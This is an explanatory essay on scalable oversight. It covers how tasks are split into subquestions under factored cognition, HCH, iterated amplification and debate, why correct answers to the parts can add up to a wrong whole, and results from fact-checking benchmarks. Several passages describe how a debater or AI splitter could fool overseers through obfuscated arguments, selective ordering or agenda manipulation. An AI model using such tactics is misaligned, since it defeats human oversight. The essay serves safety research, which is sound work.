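# Who chooses the subquestions? Trust in splitting tasks for human oversight of AI

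## What is trusted when a task is split up for a human to check?

Scalable oversight is the branch of AI safety research on supervising AI systems doing work that people cannot easily check. Developers train many AI models on human judgments. A person rates the model's outputs, and training shifts the model towards outputs that people rate well. This works only while the person can tell a good output from a bad one. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) uses the phrase "beyond human scale" for tasks that a single person can neither perform nor understand well enough to judge. Its examples include economic policy and the security of a large computer network.

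Sometimes a task is hard to check only because it is long. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (Guan, Kalai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that has to work out, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. An expert could read everything and check the answer, but that would produce only one training label. Skimming can miss small errors that matter. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that misplaced commas in laws and contracts have cost companies and governments millions. In other cases, a person could read every page and still not understand the material, as with a proof thousands of pages long in a branch of mathematics they have never seen.

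The usual approach is to split the task into questions small enough for a person to judge. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes this as a core strategy for scalable oversight but cautions that not every task can be split naturally. This strategy remains mostly a research idea. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI company using a scalable oversight protocol in production.

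Any such scheme involves choosing subquestions, answering them, and combining the answers into an answer to the original question, a step called *recombination*. A *split* is the list of subquestions together with the rule for combining their answers. The *splitter* is the person, committee or model that chooses the split. A *leaf* is a subquestion that gets a direct answer instead of a further split.

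Suppose the question is "Is this treatment plan safe?" and the plan prescribes two drugs. The splitter writes two leaves, "Is drug A safe at this dose?" and "Is drug B safe at this dose?", and the rule that the plan is safe if both answers are yes. One pharmacologist checks drug A, another checks drug B, and both correctly answer yes. But nobody asked whether the drugs are safe together. If they interact badly, the plan will harm the patient, and the splitter will be at fault even though both answers were correct.

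### Four schemes and who does the work in them

Factored cognition is the general idea behind the other schemes. *Factored Cognition*, a page by the non-profit research organisation Ought, explains it as breaking sophisticated reasoning into many small and mostly independent tasks. It uses the word "recipe" for a program that describes how to break a task down, so whoever writes the recipe chooses the split. People or language models answer the leaf questions, each seeing little beyond their own question, and the recipe specifies what to do with the results. Each job stays small because the tasks are mostly independent. The pharmacologist working on drug A need not know that drug B exists, so an interaction between the two drugs can be missed.

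HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", takes factored cognition to its limit. In *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), its inventor, Paul Christiano, imagines a man called Hugh who owns a question-answering machine. The machine answers every question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine, so Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on. One person does all three jobs at every level. A reader in the comments gives the example of Hugh trying to prove a conjecture. He can't prove it directly but sees that he could if he had lemmas A, B and C, so he passes each to a copy. The copy working on A asks for three smaller lemmas, some copy further down finds its lemma easy enough to prove outright, and the copies pass their proofs back up. Nobody can build HCH, since it requires unlimited perfect copies of a person. Christiano offers it as a precise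 stand-in for "a human's enlightened judgment", which real systems might approximate. Another reader asked what ten levels could achieve if each copy had one day and ten queries, which comes to about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano guessed at something like getting from no calculus to general relativity, at least with a way of passing large documents around, and added that most people are less optimistic.

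Iterated amplification is a training method that aims at something like HCH with a model in place of the copies. In the version that Christiano and colleagues tested, a round goes as follows:

1. A person H receives a question and writes a subquestion that would help.
2. The current model X answers it. H and X repeat this a fixed number of times.
3. H reads the sub-answers and writes an answer to the original question.
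4. X trains on the question and H's final answer, so that it learns to produce in one go what H and several copies of X produced together.

The improved X then serves as the assistant in the next round. At the start, X answers at random and gives H no useful help. X therefore first learns the simple answers that H can give unaided, then slightly harder ones built from those. H chooses the subquestions and combines the answers, while X takes over answering them. Models also take over some of H's part. To save human time, Christiano and colleagues train a second model to imitate H's choices of subquestions and final answers, and they expect that a sophisticated X might eventually propose subquestions itself.

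OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), which announced the method, states the assumptions that a person can identify the clear smaller components of a piece of a task, and can do very small instances of the task, such as spotting a suspicious line in a log file. The experiments tested neither assumption. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, and a hand-written algorithm did the splitting. With between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to that algorithm per problem, the model learned almost as fast as one trained on tens of millions of correct answers. This is decent evidence that the training loop is stable once good splits are available, but Christiano and colleagues say it does not show whether people can split interesting real-world tasks.

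*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) replaces the cooperative helper with two rival AI systems, which argue in short statements before a human judge. The judge picks the winner, and the game is zero-sum. In the paper's example of counting primes, Alice states how many there are below some large number and how many of those lie in the lower half of the range, which together imply her count for the upper half. If her total is wrong, at least one of the halves must be wrong, and Bob says which. Alice then splits that half the same way, and they continue until they disagree about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. For a range of a million this takes about twenty halvings. The debater defending the answer supplies the split (here the protocol dictates it), the opponent chooses which part to pursue, and the judge answers only the final subquestion. The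 counts are recombined by addition, which the judge can check at each step. The scheme rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues treat as an empirical question whose answer may vary between settings.

### Valid splits, soundness and completeness

Write *s* for the claim that people want to check and *s*₁, *s*₂, …, *s*ₙ for the claims in its split. The split is *valid* if *s*₁ and *s*₂ and … and *s*ₙ together imply *s*:

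(*s*₁ ∧ *s*₂ ∧ … ∧ *s*ₙ) ⇒ *s*

A split is valid if correct "yes" answers to every part guarantee that "yes" is correct for the whole. Validity doesn't depend on whether the parts are actually true. The two-drug split is invalid because each drug can be safe at its dose while the plan is dangerous. Adding a third claim, that the drugs are safe together at these doses, closes that particular gap. OpenAI's announcement includes a similar third part when it splits the task of defending a set of servers and routers into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how those two attacks "might interact".

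A valid split is useful only if its subquestions are easier than the original question. Splitting the question about the treatment plan into the single subquestion "Is this treatment plan safe?" is valid but saves no work.

The whole procedure, from the question to the final verdict, is *complete* if it accepts right answers and *sound* if it does not accept wrong ones. Guan and colleagues define these terms using a prover, the party trying to convince the checker. An honest prover must be able to get a correct output accepted, and a cheating prover must fail with an incorrect one, except with small probability. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras set numerical thresholds for debate. When the claim is true and an honest debater defends it, the judge must accept with probability at least *c*, a number above one half, whatever the opponent does. When the claim is false and an honest debater attacks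 it, the probability that the judge accepts must be at most some number below one half, whatever the liar does.

By these definitions, the two-drug procedure is complete because every safe plan passes both questions, assuming a safe plan never contains a drug that is unsafe at its dose. The procedure is unsound because some dangerous plans also pass. Unsoundness is the worse failure for oversight, since a safe plan that the procedure rejected would at least get a second look.

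### The claim, and the doubt about it

Defenders of these schemes hold that people need to be reliable only on *local judgments*, which involve one subquestion and a little context. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* with a large pull request, a bundle of proposed changes to a program. One AI writes the code and another reviews it. The reviewer says a certain function returns a wrong value on a certain input. The coder traces the function step by step, and the reviewer disputes one step, a call to a software library. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the version in use differs from the documentation. A human judge can then settle the dispute by looking up the version number, without understanding the pull request.

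Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved in 2023 that, under suitable assumptions, two competing AI systems can convince a judge of the result of any computation of feasible length, while the judge consults human opinion only a fixed number of times, however long the computation. For the legal contract, a human rater would see a handful of sentences, regardless of the document's length. Irving and colleagues also argue that a judge who can follow only three statements at a time in a hundred-statement debate is still powerful in theory, although they suspect that real people would make more mistakes under this restriction. They count it as an advantage of debate that it can work even when no human could think up good subquestions. In its strongest form, the claim is that people only need to judge small, easy things correctly, even if they can't understand the whole task or split it up themselves.

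These results depend on conditions, and *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists three for debate: training must give the two systems the right incentives, their abilities must be equal, and one of them must be truthful. The paper's own protocols use only one system, but they require that the final result stay the same when a small fraction of the human answers are wrong. The paper suggests meeting this requirement through redundancy, for instance by rephrasing a question or by asking several people and taking the majority answer.

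Redundancy helps with careless or unlucky answers to the leaves, but not with a missing leaf. If ten pharmacologists agree about drug A and ten more agree about drug B, still nobody has checked how the drugs interact. To notice the gap, somebody has to judge whether the list covers everything that could make the plan unsafe. This is a *global judgment*, meaning one that requires understanding the whole task.

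The 2023 theorem does not remove this judgment. It concerns a fixed procedure, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe as a set of rules and instructions in natural language. It guarantees that the judge learns what the procedure would output, but not that the procedure suits the question. For example, a debate could establish beyond dispute that someone had followed the procedure "Check drug A, check drug B, approve if both pass", even if it was the wrong procedure for the question. When the AI systems propose their own solution and argue for it, a fixed checking procedure still determines which arguments count. So a debate can require very few human judgments and still depend heavily on one earlier judgment about the rules.

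It is unclear how far anyone can reduce the need for that earlier judgment. Finding a good split may be about as hard as solving the task. A debater who chooses the split may also prefer a bad one, such as an obfuscated argument, in which a flaw is hidden among so many plausible steps that the opponent cannot find it. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) lists as an open problem which tasks can be usefully split and how to preserve the purpose of the oversight when they are.

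Combining the answers raises the same doubt. Adding up primes is mechanical, but most real questions need more than addition. Christiano and colleagues split the comparison of two transit systems into usefulness, cost and risks, and note that combining the answers takes value judgments, such as which risks a city should accept, which a person cannot make by looking at one part. Irving and colleagues have a similar worry about letting one debater summarise the evidence and the opponent attack any piece of it. They say this works perfectly if the pieces combine by a simple operation like addition, but may not work otherwise.

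*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) makes this point with an example from AI safety. Ten research papers each give evidence that a new model is not scheming (secretly working against its developers). If each paper has a one-in-five chance of being misleading, and those chances are independent, the probability that all ten mislead is about one in ten million. If all ten instead rest on a single assumption about how such models behave, and that assumption has a one-in-five chance of being false, the probability is one in five. A reviewer who reads one paper at a time could judge each one correctly and still be unable to tell which figure applies.

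## How can correct answers to every subquestion add up to a wrong whole?

If every subquestion is answered correctly and the overall answer is still wrong, either the question was split incorrectly or somebody misunderstood the answers. This can happen in several ways, some much easier to notice than others.

### Five ways to go wrong

The simplest failure is a missing subquestion. Suppose a buyer splits "Is this house a good buy?" into "Is the building sound?" and "Is the price fair for the area?", and a surveyor and an estate agent both correctly answer yes. Nobody asked about planning permissions, so the buyer wrongly concludes that the house is a good buy without learning that a motorway will run past the garden next year.

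Sometimes the list of subquestions looks complete but the rule for combining the answers is wrong. Suppose a machine has 300 components and stops if any of them fails. Each component has a 99% chance of lasting the year, so an engineer who checks each one correctly answers "very likely to last" 300 times. The splitter's rule is that if each component is very likely to last, so is the machine. But if the components fail independently, the chance that all of them last is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. The faulty step can also be a single word. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (Chiang and Lee, 2024) gives the example of a sentence that wrongly connects two true facts with "because", claiming that Tokyo has about 14 million people because Mount Fuji is Japan's highest mountain.

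Parts can also interact, as the two drugs did. Suppose two programmers change the same program on the same day. One makes a function return metres instead of feet and corrects every existing line that uses it. The other adds a new line that calls the function and expects feet. Each change works when a reviewer tests it alone, but the two together break the program. A missed interaction is a missing subquestion about two or more parts together. Ten parts make 45 pairs and 120 triples, and the splitter has to know which of them matter.

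A term may change its meaning between subquestions. For example, a health department splits "Will this vaccine stop the outbreak?" into "Is the vaccine effective?" and "Would an effective vaccine stop the outbreak?" A clinician answers yes to the first, meaning that the vaccine prevents severe illness. An epidemiologist answers yes to the second, taking "effective" to mean that a vaccine prevents infection. The split looks valid and each expert is right about the question as they understood it, but their answers together don't show that this vaccine will stop the outbreak.

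True statements can also mislead through selection or order. If a manager of twenty funds reports returns only for the four that made money, a client who checks each figure will find no error but will still think too highly of the firm. "He lost his job and started drinking" contains the same two facts as "He started drinking and lost his job", but most readers will draw a different conclusion about who was at fault. A debater who picks the subquestions can use both selection and order to mislead.

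A splitter can technically make any invalid split valid by adding one more subquestion: "If all these answers are yes, is the answer to the whole question yes?" But answering it requires the same judgment about the whole question that the split was supposed to spare people.

### The discursive dilemma

Asking several people the same leaf question and taking the majority answer protects against one careless answer, but it introduces a problem even when the split is valid. In *The Many as One*, the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager (2004) describe this problem in courts with several judges and call it the doctrinal paradox. It is also known as the discursive dilemma.

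Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable if and only if there was a valid contract (*p*) and the defendant's behaviour breached it (*q*). List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give the judges these opinions:

| | Valid contract (*p*) | Breach (*q*) | Liable (*p* and *q*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | yes | no | no |
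| Judge 2 | no | yes | no |
| Judge 3 | yes | yes | yes |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Every judge is consistent. The defendant is liable if the court votes on the two issues and applies the law to the results, but not if it votes directly on liability. The judges hold the same opinions either way, so the verdict depends on which questions the court votes on. Kornhauser and Sager note that this choice makes no difference in most cases.

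This isn't strictly a case of correct parts and a wrong whole. If the majorities on both issues are right, the defendant is liable and the majority on liability is wrong. But the votes don't show which majority is wrong.

Suppose each judge is right about each issue 80% of the time, independently of the other judges and of the other issue. When the defendant really is liable, the court correctly finds liability about 80% of the time if it votes on the issues, but only about 70% of the time if it votes on liability. When there was a valid contract but no breach, the court wrongly finds the defendant liable about 9% of the time if it votes on the issues and about 7% if it votes on liability. On these numbers, voting on the leaves, here the two issues, makes the procedure noticeably more complete and slightly less sound.

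The conflict can be sharper than in the contract case. List and Pettit imagine three employees who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the guard is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Each employee doubts a different condition, so all three employees oppose the sacrifice. But each condition has a majority of two to one behind it, so if the company votes on each condition separately, it will make the sacrifice anyway.

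Is majority voting to blame? List and Pettit proved that the problem is much more general. They consider any rule for turning individual judgments into group judgments that meets these conditions:

- It works for every possible combination of individual opinions, provided each person's opinions are complete and consistent and include whatever follows from them.
- It treats all people alike.
- It treats all propositions alike, so that the group's answer on each one depends only on who accepts it, and in the same way for every proposition.

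No such rule can guarantee that the group's own judgments will be complete, consistent and closed under logic (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). The contract case contains most of the proof. Exactly two judges accept *p*, exactly two accept *q*, and exactly two accept "not both *p* and *q*". A rule that treats all people alike and all propositions alike must therefore give all three propositions the same answer. If it accepts all three, the group contradicts itself. If it rejects all three, the group has to accept "*p* and *q*", because it must accept either that or "not both *p* and *q*". But *p* follows from "*p* and *q*", and the group has rejected *p*.

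The usual solution is for the group to vote only on the premises and derive the conclusion from them. Its judgments are then always consistent, as long as the premises are logically independent of one another. Schemes that split a task work the same way. But List and Pettit point out that nothing marks certain propositions as the natural premises. An employee may be surer that the pay cut is a mistake than of anything about electrical safety, and may reason backwards that the danger can't be so serious. Somebody has to decide in which direction the group will reason.

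Requiring a large enough supermajority also prevents contradictions. If the group votes on *k* propositions and accepts only those that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept, then at least one member accepts everything the group accepts, so the accepted propositions must be consistent. With twenty leaves and a conclusion, each proposition needs more than 95% agreement. List and Pettit warn that a group that needs so much agreement would rarely decide anything.

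Kornhauser and Sager (1993), in *The One and the Many*, argue that neither method is always better for courts. They propose that judges who run into the paradox discuss it and hold a "metavote" on which method to use, considering, for example, whether the issues are independent and how serious the consequences are. Judges can do this because they have all heard the whole case. In an oversight scheme that gives each leaf to a different panel, nobody has an opinion on the whole to compare with the result, so nobody would know that a metavote was needed.

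Splitting a question of taste can also be a mistake. In Kornhauser and Sager's restaurant example, Patricia and Jane want to eat at a bistro and Lisa wants ribs. Patricia thinks the bistro has better food. Jane thinks the ribs are better but prefers the bistro because it is closer. Suppose the friends first vote on what should decide the matter, and food quality wins by two to one. They then vote on which restaurant has better food, and the ribs win by two to one. The friends eat ribs although two of them wanted the bistro. Kornhauser and Sager think it would be bizarre to overrule Jane like this, because people have the final say on their own preferences. Judgments of fact, however, can be wrong.

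### Choosing the questions to get the answer

So far nobody has been trying to get a particular verdict. Dietrich (2016), in *Judgment aggregation and agenda manipulation*, asks what someone could achieve by choosing the questions on purpose. In his example, the chair of a central bank's board wants the board to conclude that prices will rise. The chair knows that a majority thinks they won't. So the chair takes that question off the agenda and replaces it with two others:

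| Proposition | First member | Second member | Third member | Result of the vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices will rise (removed) | yes | no | no | rejected, 2 to 1 |
| The economy will grow (added) | yes | no | yes | accepted, 2 to 1 |
| If the economy grows, prices will rise (added) | yes | yes | no | accepted, 2 to 1 |

The board approves both new propositions, which together imply that prices will rise. The chair has told no lies and changed nobody's mind. The split is valid, and the chair put the linking step to the vote as a separate leaf, which would fix an invalid split. Voting on that step offers no protection here because the members who believe in growth are not the same people as the members who believe that growth causes inflation.

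Dietrich then works out which voting rules are immune to this, assuming that a rule must always produce complete and consistent group judgments. The strongest form of immunity would stop the chair from reversing any of the group's conclusions, including those that merely follow from its votes. For any agenda with more than one real issue, the only rules that achieve this are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts one member's judgments, and rules that give the same result whatever the votes are.

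Weaker requirements don't help much. Suppose we require only that the chair can't reverse the group's answer to a question that stays on the agenda, or any conclusion that every member accepts. If the rule must also respect unanimous agreement, dictatorship is again the only option for almost all agendas. The exceptions are agendas with at most two issues and agendas whose propositions form a chain, such as "prices will rise by at most 1%", "by at most 2%" and so on.

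These results describe opportunities, and Dietrich leaves open whether a chair would use them. In the example, the chair also needs to know roughly how people will vote. An AI system trained on thousands of human judgments may well be able to predict this.

Some oversight schemes come close to being dictatorships. In HCH, a single person, Hugh, answers every question, so a splitter has no shifting majorities to exploit. However, Dietrich assumes that each person's judgments stay the same whatever is on the agenda, and he notes that the chair could manipulate the result in further ways if those judgments changed. Copies of Hugh who each see a different fragment of the problem could easily give inconsistent answers.

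*An Introductory Course to Judgment Aggregation* (2016) describes "bundling attacks", in which someone changes the result by merging several issues into one, the opposite of what Dietrich's chair does. According to *Collective intelligence through aggregation* (2026), when a group judges three or more connected issues, some members may also be able to change the outcome by misreporting their views. Whether they do so depends on what they know about the other members and how much they care about being truthful.

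### Measured cases from automated fact-checking

Automated fact-checking is one of the few areas where researchers have measured these failures. A typical system uses a language model to split a text into single facts, looks up evidence for each fact, judges each one separately and combines the verdicts. FActScore, a widely used measure of this kind, is the share of a text's facts that the evidence supports.

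Chiang and Lee showed in 2024 that correct facts can add up to a false biography when two people have the same name. They asked a language model, Llama-13b-chat, to write a biography of Dick Hanley using passages from Wikipedia. The model wrote that Hanley was born in 1936 and died in 1970, but the first date belongs to a swimmer and the second to a man known for American football. The biography combines two men into one, yet it scores 100% because Wikipedia supports each fact separately.

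To see how common this was, Chiang and Lee collected 500 names that several people on Wikipedia share. They also changed the scoring, so that facts which a reader would take to be about one person must all be true of the same person. Human annotators scored 100 biographies from each of three models in both ways:

| Model | Each fact alone | Facts about one person together |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 98.3% | 92.1% |
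| Llama-13b-chat | 94.8% | 78.4% |
| Tulu-v2-13b | 91.9% | 83.2% |

Checking facts one at a time gave every model too high a score and ranked two of them in the wrong order. Llama beats Tulu on single facts because it is good at copying sentences from its sources, but it is worse at distinguishing sources about different people. Chiang and Lee deliberately chose ambiguous names, so the scores are inflated more than one would expect for ordinary names. The models are old by now, but the weakness in the scoring doesn't depend on the model, because any biography that merges two people will get full marks if each fact is true of one of them.

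Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built a test around misleading order. In one of their examples, a man called Mike is violent, his girlfriend Amy leaves him, and she later goes out with John. The false version puts the outing first, so that it seems to have provoked the violence. Their benchmark, MontageLie, contains 1,303 items made from summaries of books and television episodes. They produced the false versions as follows:

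1. A language model, GPT-4o-mini, lists the events of an accurate summary in chronological order.
2. A program shuffles the events. In the easiest versions 80 to 90% of all pairs of events end up in the wrong order, and in the hardest only 5 to 15%.
3. The model writes a new summary by adding the shuffled events one at a time, with instructions to treat each as happening after the last.

Annotators checked 200 of the false summaries and agreed that nearly all of them changed the meaning but left the events intact. Zheng and colleagues then gave various automatic checkers the original text along with true and false summaries. The reported score amounts to the percentage chance that a checker rates a true summary above a false one, so guessing would score 50.

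| Checker | How it reads the summary | Score |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore with GPT-4o-mini | Single facts | 50.5 |
| AlignScore | Single sentences | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole text | 64.2 |
| DoveScore with GPT-4o-mini | Single facts, plus a check of their order | 65.3 |

GPT-4o-mini does poorly but better than chance when it reads the whole summary, and no better than chance when it checks the same summary fact by fact. Zheng and colleagues tested models from 2024 and 2025, and a current model would probably do better on the whole text. It could hardly do better on single facts, since the true and false versions contain the same facts.

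Zheng and colleagues designed DoveScore to check the order of events as well as the facts. It separates events from timeless facts, checks each one, and then compares the order of the events in the summary with their order in the source. It scores almost 15 points higher than FActScore but only one point higher than having the model read the whole text, and on the hardest items it does slightly worse than the best whole-text reader. So the repair works for a failure its designers already knew about, but in this test it only made fact-by-fact checking about as good as whole-text reading.

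Splitting can still help some checkers, though it hurts others. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) compared checking with and without a split across several datasets and checkers. On short claims from Wikipedia, a weak checker called AlignScore improved from 54.8% to 56.9% accuracy when each claim was split into about four pieces (the figures give equal weight to supported and unsupported claims). A stronger checker, MiniCheck, fell from 80.0% to 71.1% on the same pieces. *MiniCheck* (2024), the paper that introduced the stronger checker, had already reported that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4 and had mixed effects on specialised checkers, while multiplying the cost by two to four.

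Hu and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Let *A*(*k*) be a checker's accuracy on text of complexity *k*. Splitting reduces the complexity from *k*ₒ to a smaller *k*_d, which makes each judgment easier, but it also adds errors. Splitting pays off when

*A*(*k*_d) × (1 − *E*) > *A*(*k*ₒ) × (1 − *e*ᵣ)

where *e*ᵣ is the chance that a single search for evidence goes wrong, and *E* covers both the errors in the split and the errors from all the extra searches. A strong checker loses little accuracy on complex text, so it has little to gain on the left-hand side. Hu and colleagues didn't measure *E* directly, but they did vary the length of the text and the number of pieces. For single sentences, the checker's F1 score (a standard measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) fell from 0.94 without a split to 0.85 with nine pieces. For texts of nine sentences it rose from 0.62 without a split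 to 0.73 with six pieces, then dropped back to 0.62 with nine.

Hu and colleagues found that splitting a task helps most when a weak checker faces very complex material. This is fairly encouraging for human oversight, because a person checking work beyond human scale is in that position. But their results also suggest that cutting the task into ever smaller pieces will eventually do more harm than good.

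Hu and colleagues also looked at cases where the checker was right about the unsplit text but wrong after the split. Many of the errors they found match the failures above. Some splits left out a central claim or a logical connection such as cause or contrast. Others contained vague wording or changed the original meaning. In one example, a text about the Su-57, a Russian fighter aircraft, ends with a sentence on what the aircraft's success will depend on. One splitting method dropped this sentence. Another produced the leaf "Another factor is its ability to meet the needs of the Russian military", which leaves unclear what the factor affects and what "its" refers to.

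Results improved when a model was asked to reread the whole text alongside its split and to find and fix such errors. On one dataset of ChatGPT answers, this step raised accuracy from 57.9% to 67.0% for the method that splits text most finely.

Bad splits are not inevitable. *VetScore* (2026), which describes a system for checking answers to veterinary questions, reports a manual check of 120 short segments and their splits. Eleven had problems, including five small shifts in meaning, and none had an omission. Correcting the faulty splits changed the average score across all 120 by only 0.006. This is good evidence that a current system can split a short passage faithfully, but it provides no evidence about connections between passages, because each check covered only one segment.

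Splitting a claim too little also causes errors. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found in its error analysis that when a claim with several parts was left whole, the checker tended to accept it on evidence for only some of them. *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) found that splitting improved results only when each piece came with evidence selected for that piece. Giving every piece the same evidence for the whole claim brought no reliable gain and sometimes made results worse.

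A text is true only if all of its claims are, so the natural way to combine the scores is to take the lowest one among the leaves. But then one mistake by the checker can cause an entirely true text to be rejected. Hu and colleagues therefore follow earlier work in using the harmonic mean, a kind of average that gives extra weight to low scores, and accept a text if the result is above 0.5. However, a rule that tolerates mistakes in individual scores will also accept some texts that contain false claims. Suppose nine claims score 0.95 and a tenth, which is false, scores 0.2. The harmonic mean is about 0.69, so the system accepts the text even though the checker correctly spotted the false claim.

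### Who could notice?

Imagine two versions of a split, one good and one bad, that contain the same leaf with the same correct answer. A person who sees only that leaf has no way of telling which version it came from, however careful or expert they are. This settles most of the cases:

| What went wrong | Could someone who sees one leaf notice? | What a person would need to see |
|---|---|---|
| A subquestion is missing | No | The full list, with enough knowledge of the task to spot the gap |
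| The combining rule is wrong | No | The rule and all the leaves |
| Two parts interact | No, unless one leaf mentions the other part | Both parts side by side |
| A term changes meaning | Sometimes, if the wording is vague | How each person understood the term |
| True parts mislead by selection or order | No | The source and the finished whole |
| Majorities on the parts and the whole conflict | No | The same people's opinions on all the questions |

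The shifted term is the only failure that a leaf checker has a fair chance of catching. A checker who receives the leaf about "another factor" can send it back and ask what the phrase means, but will do so only if the wording looks unclear. "Dick Hanley died in 1970" looks clear, and a checker who finds the right Wikipedia page has no reason to ask whether another leaf is about a swimmer with the same name.

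In a tree with several levels, people in the middle can catch some of the remaining errors. Whoever split a branch can notice a question missing from it, and whoever combines two leaves can notice that they interact. But if a cardiologist's branch contains drug A and a psychiatrist's branch contains drug B, nobody sees both drugs until those branches join, which may be at the top. Likewise, people below the top can't notice a question missing from the top-level list, because they don't have that list.

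The person at the top can't see the interaction either if they receive only "yes" from the cardiologist's branch and "yes" from the psychiatrist's, because those answers leave out the drug names. To catch it, they would need answers that include the drugs' names and doses, and they would need to know that this pair was worth looking up.

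## Is choosing the split as hard as solving the task?

Somebody has to think to ask about the drug interaction before anyone can catch it. Every hard question may have a good list of subquestions, but the list only helps if the splitter can find it.

Idealised debate, in which both debaters play perfectly, reaches the right answer if some tree of subquestions supports that answer and the judge can verify every leaf. A perfect debater will find this tree, but in HCH, Hugh has to find it himself. HCH would be nearly equivalent to idealised debate if Hugh and his copies could consult a *decomposition oracle*, an imaginary device that supplies the right split for any question. Without one, Hugh may not know what to ask, even if a copy is ready to answer every question in the tree.

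An exercise from linear algebra shows the difference. Let *T* be a linear operator on lists of seven numbers, meaning a rule that turns each list into another by multiplying its entries by constants and adding them up. *T*² means applying *T* twice, and *I* leaves a list unchanged. The task is to prove that *T*² + *T* + *I* is never nilpotent, or in other words that applying it over and over never turns every list into zeros. The proof splits into five claims:

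1. There is a list *v*, not all zeros, that *T* simply multiplies by some number *λ*.
2. *T*² + *T* + *I* therefore multiplies *v* by *λ*² + *λ* + 1.
3. *λ*² + *λ* + 1 = (*λ* + ½)² + ¾.
4. This number is always positive.
5. Multiplying *v* by a positive number again and again never produces zeros, so the operator is not nilpotent.

A judge who remembers school algebra can check claim 3 without knowing what "nilpotent" means, and can check claim 1 by looking up a theorem. But someone who has just learned the word is unlikely to think of starting with *v*. The number seven may even mislead them, since all that matters is that it is odd.

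### Why understanding has to come first

People usually let each answer suggest the next question instead of writing out a complete split first. For example, a doctor with a tired patient orders a blood test, learns that the patient is low on iron, and then asks whether the patient is losing blood somewhere.

HCH allows this, because Hugh can wait for one answer before asking the next question. But he has limited time, perhaps an hour, which limits how many times he can switch between asking and learning. A simple model shows why this limit could matter. Let *y* be Hugh's progress on a question of difficulty *d*, which he solves when *y* reaches *d*.

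It isn't believable that each sub-answer covers a fixed fraction *c* of a question's difficulty, because then about 1/*c* subquestions would be enough for any question, however hard. One good hint may nearly finish a textbook exercise, but one fact about prime numbers barely helps someone prove Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

It is more plausible that each sub-answer adds a fraction *c* of the progress Hugh has already made, because people who understand more ask better questions. If he starts at *y* = 1, then after *t* subquestions

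*y* = (1 + *c*)ᵗ

With *c* = 0.1 and time for 30 subquestions, Hugh reaches about 17. A person who thinks alone for decades, gaining only a thousandth as much from each question, overtakes Hugh after about 29,000 questions and reaches around 10⁴³ after a million. More copies don't raise Hugh's limit, because they give him answers but not the time to ask more questions. He therefore can't solve anything harder than 17, even if every copy answers perfectly.

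The numbers are invented, and the model may be too pessimistic. A copy that returned a very good explanation with its answer could raise *c* a lot. But the model shows a limit that adding more copies doesn't obviously remove.

If Hugh asks a copy what he should ask, the copy also has to learn by asking and answering questions, because it doesn't understand the problem either. Later, Hugh's request becomes "What should I ask next, given everything I have found out so far?", and he has to write all of that down. Some of it won't fit in a message, such as a skill that takes hundreds of examples to learn. Delegating the choice of split therefore helps only if choosing is easier than solving the task.

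Everyday experience suggests that useful subquestions are often hard to find, since people sometimes stay stuck on a problem for a long time. Someone who is stuck usually has plenty of questions they could answer but can't think of one that would help.

This argument is much weaker against debate. A debater may already understand the problem when it proposes a split, and the judge only has to follow it. Debate still requires a hard judgment about the whole task, but the debater makes it.

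### Could a large enough tree search for a good split?

Defenders of iterated amplification reply that the splitter may not need insight if there is enough labour to try many splits. That labour could be enormous, because if everyone in the tree asks two subquestions, the number of people doubles at each level. A tree with 99 levels below the top contains 2¹⁰⁰ − 1 people, or about 10³⁰.

Nobody has to run this whole tree in iterated amplification, because the current model stands in for everything below it. Each round of training therefore adds roughly one level. If training worked perfectly, 99 rounds would be enough, and even if imperfect training made the process a hundred times longer, it would take 9,900 rounds, which is a lot but not absurd. A group of 10³⁰ people also needn't reason like an individual, and could compare far more splits than one person would have time to consider.

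Suppose the people in the tree compare 1,024 candidate splits, each with two subquestions, every time they split a question. Handing out the candidates takes ten levels of doubling and asking the subquestions takes one more, so each stage of splitting uses eleven levels. A tree with 99 levels then has room for nine stages, compared with 99 if nobody searches. Comparing about a million candidates takes 21 levels per stage, so only four stages fit. Even a million is a small share of the possibilities, since a vocabulary of just 1,000 words yields 10³⁰ ten-word strings. Nearly all of them are nonsense, but the people searching still need a good idea of where to look.

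They also need to recognise a good split when they see one. If one candidate in a million is good and people mistakenly approve one bad candidate in a thousand, they will approve about 1,000 bad splits for every good one. Asking more people helps if they make different mistakes, but copies of Hugh will tend to make the same ones. A similar problem affects the answers. If people pass whatever seems important up the tree, the messages that reach the top will be the most persuasive out of an enormous number, whether or not they are true, and this can happen even if everyone is honest.

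Search looks much more promising in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof and reject bad candidates. No comparable check exists for the treatment plan, where a split that omits the drug interaction looks tidy and produces a confident answer.

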